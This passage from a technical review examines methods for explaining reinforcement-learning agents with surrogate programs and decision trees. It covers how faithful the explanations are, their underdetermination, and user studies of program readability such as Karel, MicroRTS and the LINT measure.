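The method in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, called EXPLAIN, needs only a fixed set of the agent's recorded runs. It adjusts a simple policy, such as a linear formula, to choose actions with a high advantage (the action's value minus the value of the agent's usual behaviour in that state) while giving every action nearly the same probability as the agent does. The motivating example is financial trading, where buying or not buying usually makes little difference, but a few large price movements account for most of the profit. A simple formula that cannot copy every trade should at least copy the agent's trades around those movements.

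The two goals come from a lower bound on the surrogate's return:

$$J(p) - J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{A} - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,\lVert p - \pi\rVert^2$$

The first term, 𝔸, is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions in the agent's states, and the second penalises differences between the two policies. With γ at 0.99, the factor in front of the squared difference is 495,000. This makes the bound too loose to be a useful guarantee, but it still gives a reason to pursue both goals. EXPLAIN did better than behaviour cloning on some tasks, particularly trading. But it uses no data from runs with the surrogate in control, so it can reduce serious errors in familiar states without training the surrogate to recover in unfamiliar ones.

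*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses the critic to decide where a surrogate needs more detail. The method starts with a single linear formula for all recorded states. It then finds states that are far from the centre of the formula's region and for which the critic gives the formula's action a low value. It groups these states and places new centres among them. Each centre gets its own formula, and every state uses the formula of its nearest centre. The table compares this method with placing new centres at random, with results averaged over 20 runs.

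| Task | Agent's return | Return, critic | Return, random | Formulas, critic | Formulas, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

Using the critic to place formulas mainly reduces how many are needed. On the first three tasks, random placement did about as well but needed roughly two to three times as many. On the walker task, the formulas fell well short of the agent with either placement method, and tripling their number did not help. Compounding error could explain this, because the method fits its formulas only to states from the agent's own runs, but the experiment does not test that. The critic's score is also flawed because it measures how good the formula's action is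 rather than how much worse it is than the agent's. If a lander is about to crash whatever it does, the method may add formulas there even though the existing one copies the agent perfectly.

In *Human-Readable Programs as Actors of Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Critic-Moderated Evolution*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2024) used critics to evolve a replacement policy. The evolved program chooses the agent's actions while two critics learn from the results. At intervals, the method takes the program's actions in a batch of states and adjusts them in up to 50 small steps, each in the direction that the critics rate as better. Genetic programming then searches for a program that outputs these improved actions. Scoring a candidate requires no new runs in the environment, which saves a great deal of data. Because the program's own actions generate the training data, those data include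 the consequences of its mistakes. Deproost and colleagues tested the method only on a simple navigation task with two state variables, and there was no separate neural policy for the program to explain.

### A certificate for the loss of return

*From Black Box to Executable Logic* calculates a program's loss exactly in a small task, which test runs can only estimate. The agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and only 16,944 states can occur. The researchers know what every action does in every state, so they can solve equations for the exact return of any policy and for how often it visits each state.

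They compare the extracted rules with a version of the agent that always takes its most likely action. The difference in return comes entirely from the set *D* of states where the two disagree:

$$J(\pi) - J(p) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s \in D} d(s)\,A_p(s,\pi(s))$$

Here *d*(*s*) is the state's share of the agent's visits, with later visits discounted. The advantage *A_p* is how much return the program would gain by taking the agent's action once in that state and then following its own rules. If a state has 0.1% of the visits and an advantage of 0.2, then with γ = 0.99 it adds 0.001 × 0.2 / 0.01 = 0.02 to the program's loss.

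The certificate is the same sum with the absolute value of every advantage, so it is an upper limit on the return gap in either direction. A standard worst-case bound instead assumes that each disagreement reduces the return as much as the rewards allow. The table gives typical results over 15 agents in each group.

| Program | Disagreement | Worst-case bound | Certificate | Exact gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
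| From fully trained agents | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| From undertrained agents | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 |
| From undertrained agents, then edited | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

No policy can have a return above 1 in this task, so a bound of 994 is useless. The certificate limits the difference in average discounted return only for this exact environment and distribution of starting states. It does not cover a changed maze or an error in the task description. It also does not show that the program chooses the same actions as the agent, since a disagreement in a state where both actions are equally good adds nothing to the sum.

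The certificate also adds little as a number, since anyone who can calculate it can calculate the exact gap from the same information. The sum is more useful for an explanation, because it shows which disagreements account for the gap and how much each contributes. For tasks with too many states to list, such as the lunar lander, the researchers had to return to test runs and statistical estimates.

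### When a better player is a worse description

Even before editing, the extracted rules typically had higher returns than the agents' most likely actions, so the exact gaps in the table are not losses for the program. The researchers then edited the programs from undertrained agents by adding, removing and reordering rules, keeping an edit only if it raised the exact return. Fourteen of the 15 edited programs reached the best possible return of 0.812. Typical disagreement with the agent rose slightly, from 29.2% to 31.5%, and the return gap grew from 0.366 to 0.573, so the study rightly calls the result "a repaired program rather than a faithful clone".

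Bastani and colleagues constructed an extreme example of the same conflict. An agent walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. The right-hand end of the corridor has a reward almost as large. The policy "always go left" matches the agent at every step except the turn-off, so it gets no reward. "Always go right" collects nearly the full reward but matches almost none of the agent's decisions. VIPER's loss is lower for "always go right", but "always go left" explains the agent much better because it has only one error, which a reader can find.

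DAgger on its own does not reward a program for outperforming the agent, because the agent supplies all the correct answers. It can still make a short program describe the agent's normal behaviour less accurately, because the program has to use some of its few rules on states it reaches only through its own mistakes. The agent's answers in those states may also be erratic if it never trained on them.

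A repair can also make a program more faithful. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree from a network that played a simplified version of Pong, and the tree played perfectly in 50 test runs. An automatic solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball, a failure the original network did not have. The researchers added one test at the top of the tree to select a safer action, and the solver proved that the new tree never loses. They did not check whether the network takes the same action in the states the new test affects, so the repair may have improved the tree's play without making it more faithful.

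## Does a program that chooses the same actions give the agent's reasons?

A program can match an agent in every recorded state and still depend on different features of those states. Suppose the maze runner walks up a corridor to a left-hand bend, and its three recorded decisions are forward, forward, left. At least two short programs reproduce these decisions. The wall-ahead program turns left if there is a wall directly in front, and the left-open program turns left if the cell to the agent's left is open. Otherwise, both go forward.

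As explanations, these programs are incompatible, because they read different cells. The two cells can combine in four ways, but only two combinations occur in the record:

| Ahead | On the left | Wall-ahead program | Left-open program | In the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | wall | forward | forward | yes |
| wall | open | left | left | yes |
| open | open | forward | left | no |
| wall | wall | left | forward | no |

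The programs would choose different actions at the next step. Turning left rotates the agent on the spot, so the corridor it came from is now on its left and the way ahead is open. The wall-ahead program would move the agent forward, while the left-open program would turn it left again and send it back, so if the agent goes forward, the left-open program is wrong.

That still leaves other candidates. A program that turns left only if there is a wall ahead and the left is open matches the wall-ahead program in every row except the last. To tell the two apart, we need a state with walls both ahead and on the left, such as a right-hand bend or a dead end. The evidence fits several explanations that cannot all be true, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination.

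### Matching by luck

Short records also let programs match by chance. At each sequence length, the maze study's search can try about 10,000 programs. Suppose that each of them picks one of the three actions at random at every step, with equal probability and independently of the others. The expected number that match a record of *n* decisions is

$$10{,}000 \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^n$$

This gives about 370 matches for three decisions, 41 for five and 0.17 for ten.

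The maze study almost certainly counts a sequence as correct if any program in a set matches it, so high accuracy on short sequences means little. Under the same assumptions, a set of 1,000 random programs would contain about 37 matches for each three-step sequence, so its accuracy would be practically 100%. For ten-step sequences, it would be about 2%.

Real programs differ from these imaginary ones. About a quarter of randomly built programs consist of the single word `forward`, because only four blocks in the maze language return an action. Out of 10,000 programs, about 2,500 would therefore reproduce a straight stretch of ten decisions, while the formula predicts 0.17. The formula predicts too many matches when the agent acts differently in states that look almost the same, because most small programs cannot distinguish those states. Evolution also selects programs for matching, so a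 match is less surprising than it would be for a program chosen in advance.

Eberhardinger and colleagues warned that explanations for short sequences can be false, but they consider programs for longer sequences more reliable. They leave methods for checking an explanation to future work.

### Why longer records are not enough

A longer record makes lucky matches rare, but it doesn't help distinguish between two features that almost always occur together. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a human. The car's dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the network's input includes the dashboard, it can learn to brake when the light is on. This rule fits the recorded decisions well, but it treats an effect of braking as the cause. The rule would fit more footage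 of the same kind equally well.

They also cite a driving experiment in which only some networks received the car's recent positions. These networks predicted unseen human decisions better, but they drove only about half as far and had almost twice as many collisions. A policy that chooses actions for the wrong reasons can therefore get the better score, even on held-out records.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately created the problem in several standard tasks by adding the agent's previous action to the input. In mountain car, a good policy changes direction only a few times per run, so the rule "repeat the last push" would match most of its decisions. But a car following that rule would never reverse, and would stay in the valley.

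### An agent that searches and a tree that checks squares

An explanation is easier to compare with an agent's reasons when we know how the agent works. *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming* (Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) uses such an agent, a tic-tac-toe player that runs minimax. Minimax follows the possible continuations of every legal move, assuming best play by both sides, and picks the move with the best guaranteed result.

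Two minimax players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so the researchers had theirs play 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. They recorded 319 decisions by the minimax player. Because a perfect player never loses, it must have placed at least three pieces in every game, which accounts for 300 of the decisions. At most 19 games can have lasted longer, so the record consists mostly of three-move wins against a very weak opponent.

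The next step was to evolve features, small programs that each answer a yes-or-no question about the board. This step does not use the agent's moves. A feature's fitness is the share of recorded positions in which it answers yes, or zero if the feature is already in the collection. The search ran for 50,000 generations with a population of 200 and stored the best feature every 50 generations, which gave 1,000 features. The researchers note that a feature that compares a square with itself gets the highest possible fitness but contains no information.

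The researchers then used a standard algorithm to fit a decision tree that predicts the agent's move from the answers to these questions. Only 21 of the 1,000 features contributed to the tree, so they discarded the rest and fitted a second tree. To explain a move, they follow the tree's path for that position and have the language model GPT-4o put each feature on the path into words. They do not report how often the tree's prediction matches the agent's move, either in the recorded positions or in new ones.

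They print two such paths, using (row, column) coordinates that start at (0,0) in the top-left corner. One path is convincing. The agent has pieces on (0,0) and (1,0), and (2,0) is empty, so it plays there and completes the left column. The other path has five features:

| What the program tests | Answer |
|---|---|
| The agent's piece is on (0,0) | yes |
| (1,0) is empty or has an opposing piece | yes |
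| (0,2) is occupied, or (1,2) is empty | yes |
| (0,1) is empty, or (2,1) is empty | no |
| (0,2) is empty | yes |

GPT-4o's wording for the third program ends with the question "Is (0,2) not empty?", and the study's table gives the answer as yes. Two rows later, the table also answers yes to whether (0,2) is empty, which contradicts the first answer. The contradiction comes from the wording, which obscures that the third program returned yes because (1,2) was empty. The wordings of the other five distinct programs on the two paths match what the programs do.

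The researchers' own summary of this path has a different problem. They describe it as checking whether the agent can complete the top row, but no program on the path tests whose piece is on (0,1). An invented position, with the agent playing X and about to move, shows why this matters:

```
X O .
O O .
X X .
```

All five answers match those in the table. If the path ends in the move to (0,2), as the summary implies, the tree plays in the top-right corner, which does not complete a line for X. O then wins in the middle row. Minimax would have won immediately by playing in the bottom-right corner.

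A more accurate tree would avoid this mistake but would still not describe the search. Suppose the opponent moved first and holds two opposite corners, and the agent has the centre. Neither side can complete a line on its next move, so a player who only completes and blocks lines has no reason to prefer an edge to a corner. Minimax finds that taking a corner loses against best play and taking an edge draws. A tree with enough paths could pick the edge here, and a move that minimax could pick in every other position. It would still explain each move by listing occupied squares, but the agent avoided the corner because its search found that the opponent could then force a win.

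The method did not work for Connect 4. The researchers recorded 439 decisions from games between two minimax agents that searched to different depths, and evolved 2,000 features over 100,000 generations. The tree needed 379 of these features, nearly one for every decision, so it may mostly have memorised individual positions. The researchers found both the tree and its paths incomprehensible. They suggest rewarding features that cover more squares, and extending the language with the game's rules and operations such as counting pieces.

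### Changing the state and querying the agent

A more direct test is to change one thing in a state and run both the program and the agent on the result. Each of the 25 cells in the maze runner's view can be changed to either of two other values, so each view has 50 variants that differ in one cell. Testing every variant for a sequence of 24 decisions takes 1,200 queries.

| Change to the view | Agent's action changes | Agent's action stays the same |
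|---|---|---|
| In a cell that changes the program's action | supports the program, if the new actions match | the agent may not depend on this cell |
| In a cell that the program does not read | the program has missed something | supports the program |

The top-right result is ambiguous because an agent can respond to either of two signs of the same thing. If it turns left when it sees either a wall ahead or an opening on the left, removing only one of them at a left-hand bend, where both are present, won't alter its action. Changing two cells at a time would reveal this but would require another 1,200 variants per view.

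*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) automates this kind of test without a surrogate. Starting from one state, its algorithm changes one factor by one step, such as the taxi's column or the passenger's location, and checks which action the agent chooses. If the action stays the same, the algorithm repeats the process from the new state. It returns a connected region of states where the agent chooses the same action, and the smallest changes that lead to a different one.

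They tested it on agents that drive a simulated taxi. For a state where a trained agent picked up a passenger, the region contained three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination. So the agent ignored the destination when picking up, but moving the taxi or the passenger by one step changed its action. For a state where the agent was driving south to fetch a passenger, the region contained 125 states. A half-trained agent wrongly drove north from the same state, and its region contained only that state.

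These results describe the agent exactly, but only around one decision, so they give no general rule. They also depend on how the user divides the state into factors, and large regions take a long time to search. A next step would be to compute the corresponding region for a surrogate program and compare it with the agent's. Elashkin and Grumberg did not do this, since they designed the method to avoid the errors of surrogates.

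The altered state also has to test the intended claim. A well-known explanation of agents that play Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, is that they learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. One map highlighted the tunnel, but when they mirrored the bricks to put the tunnel on the other side, the highlight did not reappear there in the same way. They warn against changes that alter more than intended. For instance, teleporting a game character to test one thing about its surroundings also changes many other things.

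Such tests were rare at the time. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that relied on saliency maps, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Researchers still have to argue for such tests. *Position* (2026) asks researchers to treat interpretations of networks as hypotheses that predict when a model will fail and which interventions will change its behaviour. One reason to do so is that a simplified model can look accurate only on familiar data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes simplified versions of language-processing networks that matched the originals less well on new kinds of input, which some handled worse than the originals and others handled better.

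### Letting the candidates disagree

Comparing evolutionary runs can expose wrong explanations. If ten runs produce programs that depend on ten different sets of cells, at most one of those sets can be the one the agent uses. But agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the runs share the same records, language and penalty for length, and so may all produce the same shortcut. If the record ends at the left-hand bend, for example, the wall-ahead program could be selected every time because it is short.

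Gross and colleagues draw the same conclusion from taxi networks that behave identically, writing that "explanations become underdetermined". Differences among five of these networks appeared when the task grew from five jobs to six. Three still always finished, while the other two finished with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.875.

The best states to query are those where the candidates disagree. De Haan and colleagues applied this idea to neural-network imitators, which are surrogates in the sense used here. They trained one network that could imitate the expert with any subset of its inputs switched off. With *n* inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, each a different hypothesis about which inputs the expert responds to. They ran these imitators, picked the states where the imitators disagreed most, and obtained the expert's action in those states.

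In mountain car and in a hopping-robot task, this procedure identified the inputs that the expert used. It needed far fewer queries than DAgger, which took hundreds in mountain car and tens of thousands for the hopper to match it. On the Atari games, choosing among the imitators by their return helped but querying the expert did not. A high return, however, shows only that a set of inputs is good enough for the task, and the expert might use others.

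The same procedure would suit evolved programs. If a search ended with 1,000 matching programs, researchers could look for altered states in which those programs choose different actions, then query the agent on those states. If each query ruled out half the programs, ten queries would leave about one. But that program would only be the best of the 1,000, and the right program may not have been among them. Neither the maze study nor the board-game study queried its agent on altered states.

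### Agents whose rule is known

Researchers can also test an explanation method on an agent whose rule they wrote themselves. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, using a simulated search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms, where an engineer removes rubble and a medic treats victims. Under the "search" rule, the agents explore every room before doing anything else. Under the "rescue" rule, they deal with rubble and victims as they find them. Under the "fixed" rule, they follow a set route and ignore both.

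The researchers fitted a decision tree to each agent with DAgger, then gave the language model GPT-4 the tree's path for one decision and had it explain the decision. For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote explanations from a sample of recorded decisions instead of the path, and with neither the path nor the sample. In some deliberately ambiguous test states, searching and rescuing led to the same action, but to different actions one step later. An expert checked 20 explanations of each kind by hand.

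| Test | With the tree's path | With recorded decisions | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the rescue rule, ambiguous states | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Identifies the search rule, ambiguous states | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Identifies the fixed rule | 80% | 5% | 0% |
| Predicts the fixed agent's next action | 40% | 65% | 35% |
| Gives the right reason for that action | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agents were rescuing people, which is what anyone would expect from the task description. This made it look competent in ambiguous states when the agent was rescuing, but it failed completely when the agent was searching.

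Accurately predicting an agent's actions is a poor substitute for checking the reason for them. On the fixed route, when given recorded decisions, GPT-4 detected that the agent moved north and south and predicted 65% of its next actions, but it never gave the right reason. When given the tree's path, it usually identified the rule but predicted fewer actions, because a path contains only the tests behind the current decision.

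These samples are small, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so a current model might score differently. The scores also measure the tree and the language model together. A similar test of genetic programming would take little effort. A researcher could write a maze rule by hand, record its decisions, and count how often the search recovers the rule. A failure would be more informative than a success, since a trained network may not follow any rule that is so easy to write down.

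### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can be plausible to its reader without being faithful, that is, without naming what determined the agent's choice. Zhang and colleagues showed 29 participants explanations of the search-and-rescue agents, and the participants could not reliably tell which ones contained invented facts. They also did not clearly prefer explanations based on the tree to those based on recorded decisions. In interviews, some said they liked an explanation as much or more even though it did not fit the agent's strategy, because it could have been true of some other agent.

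The board-game study aimed to make its explanations plausible by using patterns and hierarchies, because people are thought to play that way. The study says that this alone is probably not enough to make an explanation understandable. For an agent that works by search, a more human-looking explanation may be less faithful.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* against using separate explanations of opaque models in areas such as criminal justice and medicine. If an explanation agreed with the original model everywhere, she writes, nobody would need the original. So the explanation must be wrong in some cases, and if it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a reader cannot know whether a given case is in the other 10%.

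Her more serious objection applies even when the agreement is nearly perfect. COMPAS is a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that uses only the other two. Rudin does not claim to know how COMPAS works, but she concludes that ProPublica's model could not show that COMPAS used race.

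Her objection about the unknown 10% is weaker when the agent is available to query, because anyone can run the program and the agent on the same state and check whether they choose the same action. But a match doesn't show that they chose it for the same reason, as with the two maze programs, so her point about COMPAS still applies in full.

Rudin recommends using a readable model from the start, which for an agent means replacing the network with a readable policy. She notes that a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts new arrests as well as COMPAS does. For agents that control machines, a readable policy that performs as well as the network is not always available. Videau's evolved formulas, for example, performed far worse than a network at walking on rough ground. Someone investigating an accident also needs to understand the network that was in control.

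Looking inside the network does not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had 535.8 valid interpretations as a combination of simple logical steps. When they widened the layers from two neurons to five, the typical number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations but did not solve the problem.

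These networks are far smaller than a typical agent, and a stricter definition of a valid explanation might exclude many of the candidates. Méloux and colleagues also consider the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. On this view, an explanation is good enough if it predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it.

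Zhang and colleagues defend surrogates on similar grounds. They concede that their explanations are not guaranteed to represent the agent's actual decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be "faithful enough to be useful". People can predict what a dog will do, for example, without knowing how its brain works.

This defence holds for some purposes. A worker who shares a floor with a robot mainly needs to know where it will go next, and a program that predicts this in ordinary conditions is useful whatever the robot's network computes. Such a program is not enough to establish whether the cheese-seeking agent will still find the cheese after somebody moves it, because that depends on which feature the agent follows. It is also not enough to establish whether a system used a feature that the law forbids. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead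 of explanations. The name would suit most evolved surrogates, at least until someone has tested them against the agent on states chosen to prove them wrong.

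## Can people read the programs that evolution produces?

A program that matches its agent perfectly still explains nothing to a reader who can't follow it. Writing a policy as code does not make it readable, because a neural network is also a program. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis make this point in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, and add that researchers who call their programs readable have usually just printed a few and asserted that they are. A cart-pole network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and two outputs needs 4,480 multiplications per decision. A person could do any one of these multiplications, but couldn't tell from reading through them when the cart will go left.

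Researchers call the missing quality simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out a policy's action by following its steps. A stricter definition also requires that the person can keep the whole policy in mind at once.

### Code that never affects the action

Evolved programs often contain code that does nothing. This invented program for the maze runner has 32 nodes:

```
(if (eq-obj? (get map 2 1) wall)
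    (if (eq-obj? (get map 0 3) goal)
        left
        left)
    (if (and (eq-obj? (get map 2 1) wall)
             (eq-obj? (get map 4 4) wall))
        right
        forward))
```

Cell (2, 1) is directly ahead of the agent. If it contains a wall, the program checks whether the goal is in cell (0, 3) but turns left either way. If there is no wall, the program repeats the same test, gets the same result, and so never reaches the instruction to turn right. The nine-node program "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise go forward" chooses the same action as the longer one in every state. A hurried reader of the longer program would conclude that the agent responds to the goal and sometimes turns right.

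With the maze study's size penalty, the penalty for the 23 surplus nodes is equivalent to a little over half a sequence. Selection therefore favors the short version if both are in the population, but mutation or crossover has to produce it first. A heavier penalty may remove useful tests along with useless ones, because a test that determines one action in a thousand is penalized as much as a test that determines none. The reader then gets a short program that leaves out what the agent does in a rare emergency.

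Hard limits on size are even cruder. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) capped their formulas at 100 nodes because they considered anything larger unreadable. They note that most research on controlling size aims to prevent overfitting, where a program fits noise in its data, rather than to help readers.

Simplification removes useless code by rewriting the program. Two rules are enough for the example. The first replaces an `if` that has the same action in both branches with that action, and the second replaces a repeated test with its earlier result. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) similarly merge redundant branches when they turn decision trees into Python programs.

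Because the maze language has no loops, a computer can check that a simplification did not change a program's behavior by testing every possible input. The long program reads three cells, each with three possible contents, so there are 27 cases to check. Each additional cell triples that number, so a program that reads 15 cells needs about 14 million checks. For languages with unrestricted loops and memory, no procedure can decide in every case whether two programs behave the same way.

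Some code is useless only because of the task. Bashir and colleagues worked with Karel the Robot, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and handles markers. In one task, the robot climbs a staircase to reach a marker. A computer search had found a program that repeats four steps until the robot reaches the marker: turn left, move, turn right, move. The researchers inserted a loop that picks up markers and turns the robot around, but it never runs because the task ends as soon as the robot reaches the marker. A simplifier that analyzes only the code cannot detect that the loop is useless.

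One way to remove such code is to run the program on the recorded mazes and delete whatever never executes. If those mazes had no dead ends, this would also delete any rule for handling them. Deleting that rule is defensible in a surrogate, since no recorded decision supports it, but readers then need to know that the program does not cover dead ends.

### What readers could follow

Bashir and colleagues asked 93 people to read machine-written programs. Of these, 33 people read programs for Karel and 60 read programs for MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two players gather resources, train units and fight. The participants came from two university computing departments and were about 23 years old on average. On a scale from 1 (beginner) to 4 (expert), the MicroRTS group rated their programming experience at 1.78 on average, and the Karel group at 2.68.

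All the programs were replacement policies, not surrogates. The Karel programs came from hill climbing, which repeatedly changes one program and keeps the improvements. The MicroRTS programs came from a search that learns by playing new programs against its earlier ones. Neither method is genetic programming, but like evolved programs, the results are code that no person wrote, in a small domain-specific language.

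After a tutorial and some practice questions, participants rated how readable each program was, from 1 to 5. They then picked the video that best showed the program's behaviour. These are the average results for Karel:

| Program's task | Lines | Rating | Chose the right video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs to a marker | 5 | 4.25 | 75% |
| Find a marker in a maze | 7 | 4.03 | 69% |
| Add a marker to each existing one | 14 | 3.09 | 31% |
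| Put a marker in each corner | 12 | 2.94 | 56% |
| Put a marker in every cell | 12 | 2.53 | 66% |

The 31% is not clearly better than guessing among three, four or five videos, which would give 33%, 25% or 20%. All three fall within the margin of error, which runs from about 18% to 45% because there were so few participants.

The ratings are a poor guide to whether people understood a program. The program that most people got wrong had a middling rating, and the one with the lowest rating had almost as many correct answers as the maze program. Some participants said they could easily rule out some of its videos, so its 66% share of correct answers probably overstates how well they understood it.

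The three harder programs are longer and have nested loops. They also contain oddities that a human programmer would probably have avoided. For example, the program for filling every cell makes the robot move ten times in a row on a grid eight cells wide, so a reader has to know what happens when the robot hits a wall.

For MicroRTS, the researchers used two 11-line programs and versions of both that were lengthened to 23 lines with useless code. The average rating fell from 3.90 to 3.40 for one program and from 3.90 to 3.19 for the other. Correct answers fell from 56% to 49% and from 59% to 40%. The drops in ratings were statistically significant, but the drops in correct answers were not. Useless code clearly made the programs seem harder to read, and it probably made them harder to understand. However, the researchers wrote this code to obscure the programs, and the useless code that evolution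 leaves behind may have a larger or smaller effect.

### Readers of copied policies

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) built surrogate programs with a standard tree-fitting algorithm rather than evolution. Nineteen machine-learning practitioners compared these programs with three other kinds of readable policy for the Atari game Pong. They rated how well they could see which inputs mattered, how the policy used them, and whether it acted for the right reasons. The tree programs came first on all three. These ratings are opinions about a single game, and the participants did not have to predict any actions.

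Reading the Pong program revealed a fault. One of its six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's height, which works because the two are 99.9% correlated in the normal game. When the researchers changed that test to use the ball, the program also played well in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. They knew what to look for because earlier work had found the same fault in Pong agents, and a reader without that hint might have missed it.

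A program can be easy to follow step by step even when the simple rule behind it is hard to see. The same researchers copied a human expert's policy for fertilising maize, which gives three fixed doses 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. Their program reproduced every decision, but its first test subtracts the number of days since planting from a nitrogen reading and checks whether the result is below -17.5. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program uses sensible variables, but someone who had never seen the original schedule would struggle to recover the three dates from such tests.

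For the Atari extension of SILVER, Qian and Zhao also recruited 30 people trained in reinforcement learning and gave them a decision tree that copies a MsPacman agent. In each of four trials, participants worked out which action the tree would choose in a given state. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked how much they trusted the tree on a scale from 1 to 5. They concluded that their method substantially improves people's understanding of the agent, but showing an improvement requires a comparison, and participants worked out actions from only this one tree.

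*ReShap*, the follow-up by Qian and colleagues, describes the same design with 50 participants. It presents the answers, times and trust ratings as charts and concludes that its surrogates preserve people's comprehension and trust. But the questions do not seem to belong to its tree. The example that *ReShap* works through for this agent tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds between 0.81 and 20.08. The four questions instead give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, which fit the tree in the earlier study. On that tree, the second question has a clear answer:

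1. Feature 12 is 6,892.5, below the threshold of 14,173.3, so go left.
2. Feature 4 is 765.0, below 2,304.7, so go left.
3. Feature 2 is 6,187.5, below 6,694.6, so go left and choose action 7.

The 50 participants therefore probably read the earlier tree, and their answers are little evidence about *ReShap*'s own surrogates.

The example also shows how little such a question can test, since answering it takes only three simple comparisons between numbers. The features come from an image-processing network and have no known meaning, as both studies acknowledge. A participant could answer all four questions correctly without knowing whether the agent was chasing a pellet or fleeing a ghost.

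### Describing a program and rebuilding it

User studies are slow and expensive, so Bashir and colleagues devised a substitute called LINT, which uses language models as readers. It works in four steps:

1. One model receives the program and a description of its language, and explains the program's behaviour in plain words.
2. A second model checks that the explanation contains no programming terms or line-by-line instructions. If it does, the first model tries again.
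3. A third model writes a new program from the explanation alone.
4. The researchers compare the behaviour of the two programs, for example by action agreement, and average the results of several attempts.

The assumption is that if a program is readable, someone can describe what it does well enough for another person to rebuild it. The explanation of the Karel maze program was that the robot turns right whenever it can, otherwise turns left until the way ahead is clear, and then moves. The program rebuilt from this explanation had different code but behaved identically.

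Adding useless code to the programs lowered their scores, as it should. For MicroRTS, average action agreement fell from 0.72 for the original programs to 0.65 with some useless code and 0.58 with more. For Karel, it fell from 0.33 to 0.18 and then 0.09.

The correlation between LINT scores and participants' ratings was 0.447 for Karel and 0.278 for MicroRTS. The correlation between LINT scores and whether participants chose the correct video was 0.204 for Karel and 0.126 for MicroRTS. These correlations are low partly because they compare scores with individual answers, and people disagree about the same program. Even an ideal measure would therefore fall well short of 1. Asking the language model to rate each program's readability directly did not work, as the correlations were close to zero or slightly negative.

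Bashir and colleagues argue that simple measures such as the number of lines cannot replace LINT, but their own data only partly support this. Among the Karel programs, the two with high ratings have five and seven lines and the other three have 12 to 14, so counting lines separates the same two groups as LINT. In MicroRTS, it also separates the original programs from the padded ones. The evidence against line counts comes from three winning entries in a contest for unreadable code, which have four to nine lines. No participant rated these entries. The researchers assigned them a readability of zero, which is a fair assumption. Line counts can also mislead for short evolved programs that rely on a learned library.

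LINT measures what a language model can describe, which may differ from what a person can follow. Three of the Karel programs scored below 0.05, yet 56% and 66% of participants chose the right video for two of them. The model can also know more about strategy games than the intended reader, or less about an unusual language. *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models* (Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, 2023), an earlier version without user studies, points out another weakness in the action comparison. Programs with quite different strategies can agree on most actions, because much of a MicroRTS match consists of workers collecting resources.

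They also warn against using LINT as a fitness function. The search might then favour programs whose explanations repeat the code in disguised form, which would raise the scores without making the programs any clearer.

All these experiments used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Current models are much better at reading and writing code, so they could probably rebuild many programs that people still find hard to understand. Anyone using LINT today would have to compare its scores with human readers' ratings again.

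### Counting steps and bytes

In their 2025 comparison of copied policies, Kohler and colleagues measure how long a policy takes to choose an action and how much memory it occupies, without testing the policies on readers of any kind. They assume that a policy that is quick to run and small to store is also easier for a person to work through.

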